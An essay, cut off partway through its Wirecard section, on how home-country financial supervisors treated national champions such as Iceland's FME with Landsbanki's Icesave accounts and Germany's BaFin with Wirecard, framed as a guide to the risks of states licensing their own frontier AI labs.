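# How home regulators have treated national champions in finance, and what this suggests about states licensing their own AI labs

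## Home supervisors, national champions and forbearance

An international bank's home supervisor, the authority in the country where the bank is incorporated or licensed, has the main responsibility for supervising the whole group. Its host supervisors, the authorities in the other countries where it does business, see only the local part and have to trust the home supervisor about the rest.

If each state licensed its own frontier AI labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the arrangement would be much the same. One government would examine the lab, and people in every other country would live with the result. A government that regards its leading lab as a strategic asset has reasons to go easy on it, and may rubber-stamp its licence, granting approval without scrutiny that could lead to refusal. States have only just begun to vet AI systems,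 so it is hard to tell from AI itself whether they would do this. Bank supervisors have faced the same temptation for half a century. In some well-known cases, critics accused the home authority of shielding a prominent domestic company, as with Iceland's supervisor over Landsbanki's Icesave accounts and Germany's BaFin over Wirecard. Researchers have also compared how strictly different authorities judge the same bank, for example when more than one supervisor examines an American bank.

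### Who supervises a cross-border bank

The division of labour goes back to the failure of a West German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, in 1974. By the Basel Committee's own account, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set it up at the end of that year so that supervisors could meet regularly and close the gaps between them. In September 1975 the Committee issued its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), soon known as the Basel Concordat, which it later replaced with *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983). By then the governors had accepted that nobody can judge a bank's soundness without looking at its business worldwide. Supervisors call this consolidated supervision, and it gives the home supervisor more responsibility because that supervisor assesses the bank as a whole.

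How home and host countries divide supervision depends on the legal form of the foreign office. A branch is part of the parent bank, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the host country licenses and supervises like any other local bank.

| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency (are its assets worth more than its debts?) | Mainly the home supervisor | Home and host supervisors jointly |
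| Liquidity (can it pay what falls due?) | Mainly the host supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor |
| Deposit guarantee, within the European Economic Area | The home country's scheme | The host country's scheme |

The reasoning behind the first row is that a branch cannot be solvent or insolvent by itself, so it fails if its parent fails. The country that licenses the bank also guarantees its deposits. When a foreign bank turns its local subsidiary into a branch, savers may not notice any change, but their main supervisor and their insurer are now abroad.

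The Concordat has never been binding law, but it says that a host authority that thinks a bank's home supervision inadequate should discourage or forbid the bank's operations on its territory, or attach conditions to them. After the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the IMF (1996) singles out as the most important spur to reform, the Committee strengthened this advice. Under its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), both supervisors must consent before a bank opens abroad, and the host must judge for itself whether the home authority's supervision is adequate, considering that authority's legal powers, its administrative practices and the record of past dealings with it. These criteria mostly test whether the home authority is able to supervise, and only the record of past dealings would reveal that it has the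 powers it needs but prefers not to use them.

The Committee's current guidelines, *Consolidated supervision* (2026), keep the 1983 division almost word for word. They also acknowledge that a host's interests vary with how exposed the group is to the host country and how much damage the group could do there.

Western Europe went much further in trusting the home country. The *Second Council Directive 89/646/EEC* (1989) created a single banking licence, known as the passport, that was valid throughout the Community. CMS Law-Now's *Commission Communication on the Second Banking Directive* (1998) dates its start to 1 January 1993. The passport now covers the European Economic Area, which is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under the directive, host states could no longer require a branch of a bank from another member state to get a local licence or hold its own capital.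 The home state became responsible for supervising the bank's solvency, while the host state remained responsible for liquidity and monetary policy.

The drafters wrote in the preamble that a state should refuse or withdraw a licence if a bank had plainly chosen that state to escape stricter rules in the country where it meant to do most of its business. But the authority supposed to apply this safeguard was the home supervisor, whose leniency had attracted the bank.

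The European Union's 2013 banking directive keeps the same principle. Under its *Prudential Supervision* part, the home authority is responsible for a bank's activities in other member states too, and a host may not restrict a bank because another state licensed it. A host that finds a branch breaking the rules has to refer the matter to the home authority. So a European host supervisor has less room to act on doubts about a home supervisor than the Basel standards would give it, and it relies more on the home supervisor being candid.

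### Forbearance, champions and home bias

When supervisors protect a company, they usually do it through forbearance, which means choosing not to use, or to delay using, a power they have against a company they know or suspect is in breach or in trouble. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives a blatant American example. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, let the mortgage lender IndyMac backdate capital injections so that it looked stronger than it was and avoided further restrictions from the federal deposit insurer. Congress later abolished the office. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) traces that decision partly to the view that the office's laxity had contributed to the failures of IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Countrywide.

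Waiting can also be the right decision. As Granja and Leuz note, forcing a weak bank to admit its losses may also force it to cut lending, and a bank with temporary troubles may recover if given time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a supervisor's patience serves the public or the bank, and the eventual outcome is weaker evidence than one might expect. Kwak compares forbearance to a football team's gamble on a short play, which may have been a reasonable choice even if it fails.

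A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as a national interest. A supervisor shows home bias when it treats a domestic company more leniently than a more distant supervisor would on the same facts. Home bias is much harder to demonstrate than forbearance because it depends on this comparison. A supervisor may have waited far too long to act on its champion without showing home bias, if a distant authority with the same information would have waited too, and in most cases no distant authority had that information.

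### Capture and its channels

The usual explanation for a lenient regulator is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The idea owes most to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. They want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. They often get them because the benefits go to a few companies that care a great deal, while the costs are spread over a public that hardly notices.

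One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected farmers to press for generous limits, and railroads to press for strict ones where trucks competed with them most, on short hauls. As he expected, the limits were looser where farms had more trucks and where the average rail haul was longer. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if the public interest also mattered.

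The industries Stigler described wanted more regulation, to keep competitors out. With banks and AI labs, the fear is nearly the opposite, that a company will get its regulator to do less. Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, and think it is now probably the more common kind.

Economists have since studied how industry influences its regulators. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models in which officials move into industry jobs, firms lobby by providing information, or firms apply outright pressure. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, apply the theory to American banks and stress that capture does not imply corruption, since all the conduct involved may be legal.

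Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure. American banks spent $1.2 billion on it between 1998 and 2016, and the yearly sum rose from about $36 million in 1999 to a peak of about $88 million in 2014. These sums are surprisingly small. Citigroup spent $5.47 million on lobbying in 2016, and took in $17 billion of revenue in the last quarter of that year alone. Igan and Lambert suggest that banks need not spend more, because they face no organised opposition and because one well-chosen piece of information can be enough, for instance that strict supervision may drive banks to switch to another supervisor. Money also mostly buys access, and banks then rely on other kinds of influence.

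Careers are one such channel. An official who hopes for a job at a bank, or whose reappointment depends on politicians friendly to it, has a reason to avoid a fight. Information is another, because a supervisor learns most of what it knows about a bank from the bank. This second channel is harder to interpret, however. Moss and Carpenter draw on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in a complicated industry even a regulator devoted to the public interest may make decisions that look friendly to the companies because it needs their expertise.

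The last channel is a shared outlook. Kwak argues that financial companies won over American regulators before the 2008 crisis largely by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. In ProMarket's summary, regulators adopt views more readily from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. This could plausibly work more strongly at home, where the banker and the supervisor may have gone to the same university and may both think of the bank as "ours". The effect is nearly impossible to prove, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because a regulatory decision always has more than enough causes to explain it and nobody has data on social ties such as whose children go to school together.

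That difficulty affects the whole theory of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that observers diagnose capture far too readily, and that a plausible story is not proof. One of its examples is the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan studied the agency for the book and found that much of the pressure to favour the industry had come from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist had described the agency as a rubber stamp for the oil company BP. The book's definition of capture requires the industry's own "intent and action". By that standard, a government that protects its champion unasked, because it wants the jobs or the prestige, has not been captured,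 though the champion's foreign customers are no better off.

### Costs that fall abroad

A home supervisor can also make mistakes when no one is influencing it. National law normally makes it responsible for its own country's savers, taxpayers and financial system, so it considers what happens to them.

Suppose a troubled bank is expected to lose 3 billion euros if its supervisor waits, with a quarter of the losses falling at home. Closing it now would cost the home country 1 billion in lost credit and jobs. An authority that counted everyone's losses would close the bank, but the home supervisor waits because the domestic share of the losses is only 0.75 billion. It would act only if more than a third of the losses fell at home. In general, if *L* is the expected loss from waiting, *h* the share that falls at home and *C* the home country's cost of acting, the home supervisor acts only when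 *hL* is greater than *C*.

The deposit guarantee changes this calculation when a bank has collected its foreign deposits through branches. The home scheme must then repay those savers if the bank fails, which raises *h* and gives the home supervisor a selfish reason to be strict. This supports the passport, but only while the home country can pay and expects to. Once a bank is too large for its home country to cover the guarantee, part of the loss falls abroad again. A country that depends on selling financial services has a further reason to be strict, since foreigners must trust its licence, but the same concern may lead its supervisor to keep a scandal quiet.

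*Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* models the problem. In the model, national supervisors who fail to coordinate monitor cross-border banks too little, and a single supervisor above them would monitor more. Banks then respond by expanding through branches instead of subsidiaries, which puts more strain on the home deposit insurance fund, and some give up on expanding abroad. Practitioners describe something similar. The Vienna Initiative, a forum for authorities and banks concerned with central and eastern Europe, has written of "natural conflicts of interest" between home and host supervisors, and has complained that some hosts have no seat in the colleges, the joint committees in which supervisors discuss a particular bank.

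### Four questions for each case

A supervisor may fail to act for many reasons, so assessing a charge of favouritism requires asking whether the supervisor knew about the problem, whether it could act, whether it favoured the company, and who bore the harm.

Take an invented bank, the largest in a small country, with a branch that collects savings next door. In March the neighbour's supervisor writes to the home supervisor that the branch's loans look bad. Nothing happens. In December the bank fails, and most of the losers are foreign savers. From the neighbour's side this looks like protection, and the same ten months could have gone in any of these ways:

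- **Favour.** The examiners confirmed the warning in April and proposed a ban on new deposits. The head of the authority shelved the proposal after a call from the finance ministry, though the authority had imposed just such a ban on a smaller bank the year before.
- **Ignorance.** The examiners asked the bank about the loans, and the bank sent them forged accounts, which its auditor had approved.
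- **Lack of power.** The examiners knew by April, but the law let them intervene only once the bank's reported capital fell below the legal minimum, and this happened in November.
- **Lack of staff.** Three examiners covered forty banks, and the letter lay in a pile until autumn.

These four stories can be told apart only by the inside record, so parliamentary inquiries and court files are more useful here than press reports from the week of the collapse. The losses abroad are identical in all four, and they show that the home supervisor had a motive for neglect, not that it acted on it. The best evidence of favour in the example is that the smaller bank, which had no friends in the ministry, got the ban.

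In real cases, the effect of national pride is seldom easy to separate from deception or a lack of staff. An authority may believe forged accounts more easily when they come from a company it admires, and a parliament that is proud of its banks may see no need to pay for another examiner.

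## Iceland's supervisor and Landsbanki's Icesave accounts

Iceland's three largest banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, collapsed in the same week of October 2008. By then Landsbanki held about £4.8 billion from savers in Britain and €1.7 billion from savers in the Netherlands, in internet accounts called Icesave. It ran the accounts through branches, so Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME, after its Icelandic name) had the main responsibility for supervising them.

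Two inquiries made the internal record public. *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland* (Jännäri, 2009) assessed the country's rules and supervisors, a review that Iceland had promised the IMF as part of its rescue loan. Kaarlo Jännäri had previously run Finland's supervisor. Iceland's parliament appointed the Special Investigation Commission (2010), made up of a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and a Yale economist, to find out why the banks fell and whether anyone had been negligent. The two reports agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the FME lacked powers or neglected the ones it had. The charge of favouritism depends a good deal on which is true.

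### Banks nine times the size of the economy

The Icelandic banks' assets were less than a year's national output at the end of 2000, by Jännäri's figures. By the end of 2007, the three big banks' assets were 923 per cent of output, according to *Iceland's Failed Banks* (Flannery 2009), a study an American finance professor wrote for the commission.

Iceland's banks grew by borrowing. According to the Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks*, they partly inherited the credit rating of a state with very little debt, and the European passport gave them access to foreign markets. In 2005 alone they raised about €14 billion on foreign bond markets, slightly more than Iceland's GDP that year. In early 2006, analysts began asking who really owned the banks and how they would refinance their debts, and European bond investors almost stopped lending to them.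 The banks responded that they would rely more on deposits, but Iceland had too few savers, so they looked for depositors abroad.

Politics had influenced who owned the banks. The state had planned to spread Landsbanki's shares widely when it privatised the bank, but in 2002 the government let a single investor group, Samson, buy 45 per cent, enough for control in practice. Jännäri calls this largely a political decision. The FME disliked the purchase and approved it in early 2003 only after long deliberation. The precedent then made it hard for the authority to limit concentrated ownership at the other two banks. At least one reputable foreign bank had shown interest in the Icelandic market, but Iceland turned it down, and Jännäri thinks the reasons were probably protectionist. Successive governments and opposition leaders later praised the banks' growth, the media celebrated the bankers,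 and few people took their critics seriously.

These were national champions by any reasonable definition, though it does not follow that the FME's own staff saw them that way.

### Why Icesave was a branch

Landsbanki launched Icesave in Britain in October 2006. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010) reconstructs the decision, partly from the testimony of the bank's two chief executives, Halldór Kristjánsson and Sigurjón Árnason. The bank already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, whose staff ran the accounts. But it booked the deposits in its London branch, because British rules on large exposures would have limited how much a subsidiary could pass to its parent. Money in a branch belonged to Landsbanki itself, so the group could use it anywhere. As a result, savers depended on Iceland's deposit guarantee fund for their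 basic cover and on the British scheme for additional cover.

Landsbanki attracted deposits with high interest rates, promising Icesave customers at least 0.3 percentage points above the Bank of England's rate until the beginning of 2011. Its managers had at first feared that an Icelandic name would put British savers off, but an advertising agency told them they could never hide the bank's origin and should advertise it.

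Kaupthing made the opposite choice about a year later. It started offering its own internet account, Edge, through a British branch, but soon moved the accounts to a British subsidiary because the British press was asking what the Icelandic guarantee fund was worth. By the end of September 2008, subsidiaries held €4.2 billion of the €5.4 billion in Edge accounts across Europe. So a subsidiary was practical for an Icelandic bank that chose one before most of the money had come in.

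### The plan to move the accounts

The commission found that Icesave hardly figured in the Icelandic authorities' records until 2008, although the deposits had grown fastest in 2007. That changed after the failure of the British mortgage lender Northern Rock led the British press to look for other weak banks. Between 10 February and 22 April 2008, savers withdrew close to £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of its deposits.

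Landsbanki had begun to consider moving the accounts into a British subsidiary, which would make the British scheme responsible for the whole guarantee. In February its lawyers set out three routes and recommended a court procedure that would probably take six months. The quicker alternative was to write to all customers and treat silence as consent, but the lawyers doubted this was legal.

The larger obstacle was that assets would have to move along with the deposits, because a subsidiary must hold its own assets against what it owes savers. According to Árnason, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial supervisor, wanted Landsbanki to transfer a fifth of the whole bank's assets to Heritable in a single transaction, against deposits of close to £5 billion. This would have left other creditors with claims on a weaker parent bank. Jännäri adds that conditions in the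 bank's loan agreements and limits on large exposures hindered the plan, and that Landsbanki would have needed more time. Landsbanki had been free to use the money deposited in the branch, and by 2008 it could not easily put it back.

Landsbanki also seems to have lost interest in the transfer. On 4 April its chief executives wrote to the FSA that the transfer was urgent and the best course. On 24 April, two days after the run ended by the commission's dating, they wrote that a transfer belonged to the bank's medium- or longer-term strategy. In May Landsbanki launched Icesave in the Netherlands, again through a branch.

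Icelandic officials knew the banks were in serious trouble. In January Kristjánsson had told the central bank that Landsbanki could not withstand a run on Icesave, and on 30 March Árnason told it that the likelihood of the Icelandic banks surviving was "very, very little". On 1 April Davíð Oddsson, chair of the central bank's governors, told ministers that savers had just withdrawn £193 million in a few days and that Landsbanki could withstand about six more days like those.

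Oddsson had sounded quite different to foreigners. On 3 March he assured viewers of Britain's Channel 4 that the banks were sound, and that guaranteeing all the deposits would "not be too much for the state to swallow". A central banker cannot say on television that a bank may fail, since saying so could make it fail. But Oddsson also told the governor of the Bank of England, in a private meeting the same day, that the banks' situation was "pretty good". He had already told Iceland's prime minister in February that the rating agency Moody's was worried about Icesave. This is probably the clearest sign in the record of an Icelandic authority shielding a national champion from a host country, though the authority was the central bank and not the FME.

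### The collapse and the bill

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and credit markets froze. On 29 September the Icelandic government announced that it would take over three quarters of Glitnir. Landsbanki held a large block of Glitnir shares as security for a loan to one of Glitnir's main owners, so the announcement damaged Landsbanki too. Over the following week savers withdrew about another £500 million from Icesave. On Friday 3 October the FSA demanded that Landsbanki put some £200 million into an account at the Bank of England by Monday morning. Landsbanki asked Iceland's central bank and government for the money, and they refused.

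On 6 October parliament passed an emergency act that let the FME take over banks. The FME took control of Landsbanki and Glitnir the next day, and of Kaupthing on 9 October. Britain meanwhile froze Landsbanki's UK assets under a law best known for its anti-terrorism provisions.

Iceland moved deposits at branches in Iceland into new state-owned banks, so savers at home lost nothing. Savers at the British and Dutch branches had a claim on Iceland's guarantee fund. The Special Investigation Commission's *The Depositors' and Investors' Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general* gives most of the figures needed to value that claim. Flannery's numbers imply that Iceland's output in 2007 was about 1,230 billion krónur (ISK).

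| Autumn 2008 | ISK billion | Share of 2007 output |
|---|---|---|
| All deposits in Icelandic banks | 3,100 | 252% |
| Deposits in their foreign branches | 1,700 | 138% |
| Amount the fund guaranteed | 722 | 59% |
| The fund's own assets | 13 | 1% |

The fund could have paid less than 2 per cent of what it guaranteed. It also held promises of ISK 6 billion from the banks, which became almost worthless when the banks fell. Jännäri puts the fund's assets at ISK 15 billion, which makes no practical difference. The króna's fall in 2008 somewhat inflates the first two rows, because it raised the value of foreign deposits in krónur. But the deposits in foreign branches still exceeded a year's output at the rate of the last quarter of 2008, when Iceland produced ISK 398 billion.

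A guarantee fund like this is not meant to survive the failure of a country's whole banking system. Icelandic law required the fund to hold 1 per cent of the previous year's average guaranteed deposits, and Jännäri notes that a major failure would also have exposed the weakness of other European countries' schemes. Iceland was unusual in having so small a tax base behind its fund. The currency made this worse, because British savers wanted pounds and the three banks' foreign deposits at the end of 2007 were already eight times the central bank's foreign exchange reserves.

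The British and Dutch schemes paid the savers, with their governments' support, and then asked Iceland to reimburse the guaranteed minimum of €20,887 per depositor. Iceland twice put settlement agreements to a referendum, and voters rejected them both times (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013, *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes*). The two countries could also recover their money from Landsbanki's estate. The emergency act had moved depositors, including those at foreign branches, ahead of ordinary creditors, and the estate finished paying these priority claims in January 2016. Much of the final loss therefore fell on the banks' bondholders and other lenders.

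### What the FME knew and left undone

The FME had fewer than 25 employees in 1999, about 45 in 2007 and about 60 by early 2009, when roughly half worked on banks. If the share was the same in 2007, about 22 people supervised banks with assets of more than nine times national output, or about 40 per cent of a year's national output per supervisor. More than a quarter of the staff left in 2006. Many of the best went to the private sector, which paid far more.

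The banks were partly responsible for the FME's small budget. Supervised companies fund the FME through a levy, and its board has to consult a committee of them before it proposes a budget. According to Jännäri, the industry used this committee and other lobbying to hold down increases until about 2007. This is relevant to the charge of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the industry did act to limit the supervisor's resources. Banks did not need to ask for leniency in particular cases if the FME lacked the money to examine them closely.

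Iceland's supervisor did check some things, including large loans. Icelandic law, following European rules, forbade a bank to lend more than 25 per cent of its own capital to one customer or group of linked customers, because a bank that lends too much to one borrower may have to keep lending when that borrower gets into trouble. Arguments over the limit were always about which customers counted as linked.

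Landsbanki's dispute with the FME concerned loans to Björgólfur Thor Björgólfsson, who with his father owned Samson, the bank's largest shareholder. He also held nearly 39 per cent of the drugs company Actavis. On 22 March 2007 the FME wrote to Landsbanki that loans to Actavis should be counted with his other debts, and that together they came to at least ISK 51.3 billion, or 49.7 per cent of the bank's capital, almost twice the limit. Landsbanki disagreed. The FME let it report the loans separately for that quarter but said it would not accept this again. Landsbanki listed them separately in its next report too. Nothing further happened until September, when a company more than 80 per cent owned by Björgólfsson bought out and refinanced Actavis, and the FME dropped the case. In October 2008 he and his companies owed Landsbanki nearly €1 billion, including €153 million that it had lent to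 one of the companies on 30 September, when the bank was running out of foreign currency.

The FME also found that Kaupthing's loans to the retail group Baugur and its associates had reached 31 per cent of capital, and Kaupthing kept reporting the loans as unrelated until it failed. Baugur's group had also borrowed heavily from the other two banks, and its debts to all three peaked at €5.5 billion, about 53 per cent of their combined capital. The FME had the data to see this, but the central bank, which was responsible for the stability of the whole system, had not asked for them, and neither institution did anything to limit the risk.

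The Special Investigation Commission concludes that the FME should have used its authority more purposefully. Besides enforcing the limit on large loans, it could have made the banks hold more capital as they moved into riskier business, but it never used that power. The FME had originally required Samson to do nothing except own its stake in Landsbanki, which kept the owners from pledging their shares in the bank for other ventures. The commission regrets that this condition lapsed in June 2006, subject to certain preconditions.

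Jännäri puts more weight on what the FME could not do, though he also calls the supervisors "too timid". The FME had no power to take over a failing bank. An official working group had recommended wider powers of intervention in February 2006, but the government brought no bill to parliament until the emergency act of October 2008. Icelandic legal tradition gave officials little discretion, and the banks had good lawyers and constantly changing webs of holding companies. He thinks an attempt to stop the banks expanding abroad would probably have failed on legal grounds, and that national pride would have made it futile anyway.

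The two accounts are largely compatible because they mostly concern different powers. The FME could not have closed Landsbanki in 2007 or readily barred it from Europe. It could have insisted on the 25 per cent limit and demanded more capital, and either would have slowed the growth. It is less clear why it did neither. Fear of losing in court would explain the prolonged arguments over linked borrowers, but it is a weaker explanation for why the authority set Landsbanki a deadline and then let it pass.

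Some of the FME's failures came from a lack of information. Its inspections in autumn 2007 found poor controls at the banks but loans of fairly good quality. The banks supplied their own liquidity figures, and at least one bank may have deliberately misreported them. The authorities had planned to check those figures on site in October 2008.

Officials discussed the guarantee fund's weakness repeatedly in 2008 without settling anything. The minister of business affairs had a draft bill on deposit guarantees from January but did not submit it to parliament. The commission found that officials disagreed about whether the state would have to step in if the fund ran out of money, and that they answered foreign inquiries hesitantly and sometimes late. The fund was legally a private foundation whose board came largely from the financial industry. Its chairman was also a director at the ministry,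 so a foreign authority writing to him might get its answer from either the fund or the ministry. The FME did rather better on this issue, sending the ministries written questions about crisis planning in November 2007 and pressing them from spring 2008 to say what the government would do for the banks in a crisis. Jännäri thought that some of the ministries' representatives felt less urgency than the FME and the central bank did.

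### Why the hosts let the accounts grow

As host regulators, the British and Dutch authorities still shared responsibility for the branches' liquidity. Britain's FSA had largely given up this role by granting Landsbanki a Global Liquidity Concession, valid until 2011, which let the parent bank manage the British branch's liquidity under the FME's supervision. Landsbanki could hardly have used British savings so freely across the group if the FSA had kept the control that European law left to it.

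The concession looked less reckless when the Icesave accounts began. Rating agencies and supervisors, in Iceland and abroad, at first welcomed the turn to retail deposits, which they considered more reliable than bond markets. Britain's FSA also tended to defer to the home authority. Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs* reports that in 2005, when Kaupthing was about to buy the British bank Singer & Friedlander, a former chief executive of the target told the FSA that Kaupthing's accounts and management seemed strange. The FSA replied that it would not interfere with a bank under Iceland's regulator, and a parliamentary committee later wrote of the FSA's "impotence".

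In March 2008 the Bank of England told Oddsson that it feared large withdrawals that could spread to other banks, and the FSA told Landsbanki that there was reason to suspend the concession. On 23 May the FSA was still complaining that the two sides had not settled new liquidity standards for the branch. The FSA had little leverage by then, because a public restriction on new deposits might have started a run, and private pressure did not stop deposits from coming in. The commission notes that the FSA in particular pressed for the move to a subsidiary that summer.

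Icesave opened in Amsterdam in May 2008, weeks after the British run began. British newspapers had been questioning the Icelandic banks since February. Even so, the passport prevented the Dutch authorities from requiring a local licence. The branch had taken in €1.7 billion by September, well over €300 million a month. Neither the Netherlands nor Britain had a formal agreement with the FME on exchanging information.

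Better information from Iceland might have helped both. Several foreign supervisors and central banks told Jännäri that the Icelandic authorities were friendly and cooperative. Others complained of slow replies, and some felt that the Icelanders had protected their banks and played down foreign worries. The FME and the central bank called this unfair. The minutes of the March meeting at the Bank of England support the complaint against the central bank. The evidence against the FME is thinner, and in some of the cases that foreign supervisors complained about, the FME did not have the information they wanted.

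### The EFTA Court's ruling

The EFTA Court, which hears cases against Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein under the European Economic Area agreement, had to decide whether Iceland itself owed the money. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the agreement in those countries, brought case E-16/11 with the European Commission's support. *Judgment of the Court* (2013) records that the Authority asked for a declaration that Iceland had broken the directive on deposit guarantees by failing to ensure that Icesave depositors received the minimum compensation. The Authority also alleged discrimination, because Iceland had put domestic savers first.

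The court dismissed the whole application on 28 January 2013. It read the directive as requiring states to set up a guarantee scheme, recognise it officially and supervise its proper functioning. Iceland had a scheme, and banks were supposed to finance it. The court held that nothing in the directive obliged the state to ensure compensation when a systemic crisis overwhelmed the scheme, in a passage quoted in *Iceland wins case over failed bank* (2013). DIPublico's *Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme* notes that the judges called the collapse of the Icelandic banks an "enormous event". The guarantee fund's own debts were a separate issue, and a later note on EurActiv (2013) records that the British and Dutch authorities filed claims of up to €3.5 billion against the fund in February 2014.

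The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, objected that the ruling made European deposit guarantees significantly less effective. The objection seems right about incentives. A home country that must pay the guarantee has a selfish reason to be strict, and under the ruling that reason is weakest where the banks are largest relative to the country, because their failure overwhelms the scheme. But this weaker incentive cannot explain how anyone behaved before 2008, because Icelandic officials did not then know whether the state was liable, and some feared that it was.

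### Favour, or a supervisor too small for its banks

The FME knew enough to act. By March 2007 at the latest, it knew that Landsbanki had lent far too much to its principal owner, and by early 2008 it knew that the guarantee fund was weak and that the Icesave accounts were exposed to a run. It did not know how bad the loans were. Flannery thinks it quite possible that the banks were already insolvent when the state seized them, but he could not reach a firm conclusion even with hindsight.

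Iceland's supervisor had some of the powers it needed, and they would have been most useful early. According to Cayman Compass' *Iceland bank meltdown under microscope*, the Special Investigation Commission concluded that the collapse was inevitable by the end of 2006, and that Icesave was the biggest missed opportunity of 2008 to limit the damage. Landsbanki launched Icesave in October 2006. If the commission is right, British and Dutch savers made nearly all their Icesave deposits after the bank was beyond saving, and stricter supervision from 2007 on would have reduced their exposure without preventing the failure.

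The evidence that Iceland's authorities favoured the banks is mixed. The government chose Landsbanki's owners for political reasons and resisted a foreign competitor. The central bank gave foreigners reassurances that its own minutes contradict, and in 2008 it exempted deposits in foreign branches from its reserve requirements, a decision Jännäri calls ill-advised. The FME's conduct looks less like favouritism. It resisted the sale to Samson and refused a few purchases of large bank holdings, including one in Glitnir. After it objected, Kaupthing gave up its shares in Exista, Kaupthing's largest shareholder, though Exista kept its stake in Kaupthing. The FME also kept arguing with all three banks about large loans, but it rarely forced them to comply. The best evidence of favouritism would be a small Icelandic bank, without friends in government, that was punished for breaking the same limit,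 but neither inquiry offers such a case.

It is hard to show that a foreign authority in the FME's place would have stopped Icesave in 2006 or 2007. Foreign observers offer only a rough comparison, but they were not much quicker to see the danger. An IMF team in April 2008 found the banks vulnerable but the position reassuring in many ways, and Sweden's central bank thought the situation difficult but not impossible to handle. The FSA was tougher than the FME that spring, but it had British savers to protect, and until then it had left the branch's liquidity to the Icelandic authorities. Still, a foreign authority with more staff and no history with the banks' owners might well have enforced the lending limit.

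Iceland suffered enough from the collapse that even a selfish state would have had reason to prevent it. It lost its banking system and its credit, and had to go to the IMF. Abroad, British and Dutch savers got their money, but their governments waited years for repayment and foreign lenders lost heavily. A supervisor concerned only with Iceland's interests would have been strict with Landsbanki, above all about the branch, because its deposits fell under Iceland's guarantee. Árnason told the commission that it had not occurred to anyone that there was even a remote chance of such a collapse. That is hard to accept for the final months, given his own warnings in March 2008, but it is believable for 2006.

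Most likely, the FME was small and timid, the banks had helped to keep it small, and the country's leaders saw no reason to strengthen it. Most of the favourable treatment came from the government, through the sale of the banks and the delay in giving the FME wider powers. The FME itself favoured the banks mainly by being lenient with them, and only its treatment of Björgólfsson's loans is not quite explained by weakness alone.

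## Germany's BaFin and Wirecard

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, announced that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency, the first company to do so while a member of the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies. The *Financial Times*, a British newspaper, had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, had banned investors from making new bets against the company's shares and reported two of the newspaper's journalists to prosecutors.

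Wirecard appears at first to be a clearer case than Landsbanki of a home supervisor protecting a champion. Iceland's FME was lenient with Landsbanki but did not go after the bank's critics, as BaFin did with Wirecard's. BaFin was also a large authority in a rich country. However, it had surprisingly little power over Wirecard's accounts, and the company deceived nearly everyone who looked at them.

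### Profits from three partners

Wirecard earned fees by processing card payments for shops. Where it had no licence, chiefly in Asia, it said it worked through local partner companies, and that the money they owed it went into escrow accounts, which a trustee manages for both sides. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021) reconstructs this business from press and audit reports. In 2016 and early 2017, three partners supposedly brought in about half of the group's revenue and more than 90 per cent of its profit. Reporters looking for them found a largely empty office suite in Dubai and, in Manila, an office shared with a tour bus company. Wirecard reported pre-tax profits of €1.9 billion between 2015 and March 2020, but without the Asian business, which was apparently invented, it lost €740 million.

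Most professionals believed the reported figures. The auditor EY approved the accounts for every year from 2009 to 2018. The share price rose from €17 to €135 between 2013 and 2018, and for a time Wirecard was worth more than Deutsche Bank. In *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a 2020 study for the European Parliament, Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues note that the American rating agency Moody's kept the company at investment grade throughout 2019, and that far more analysts recommended buying the shares than selling them.

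### Who was investigated after each accusation

Accusations against Wirecard go back to 2008. After most of them, the authorities looked into the critics as well as the accounts. FREP, in the last column, was a private panel that examined listed companies' accounts.

| | Accusation | Action on the critics | Action on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A shareholders' association alleges a manipulated balance sheet | Courts convict some traders of market abuse | FREP starts an examination but has to stop because of a lawsuit |
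| February 2016 | The anonymous Zatarra report alleges fraud and money laundering | BaFin reports traders to prosecutors | FREP, already examining the 2014 accounts, finds no error |
| February 2017 | *Manager Magazin* questions €250 million of receivables | BaFin briefly looks for manipulation | BaFin asks FREP about the article, and FREP sees no sign of error |
| Early 2018 | An American group attacks the purchase of an Indian company | BaFin investigates and finds no manipulation | None |
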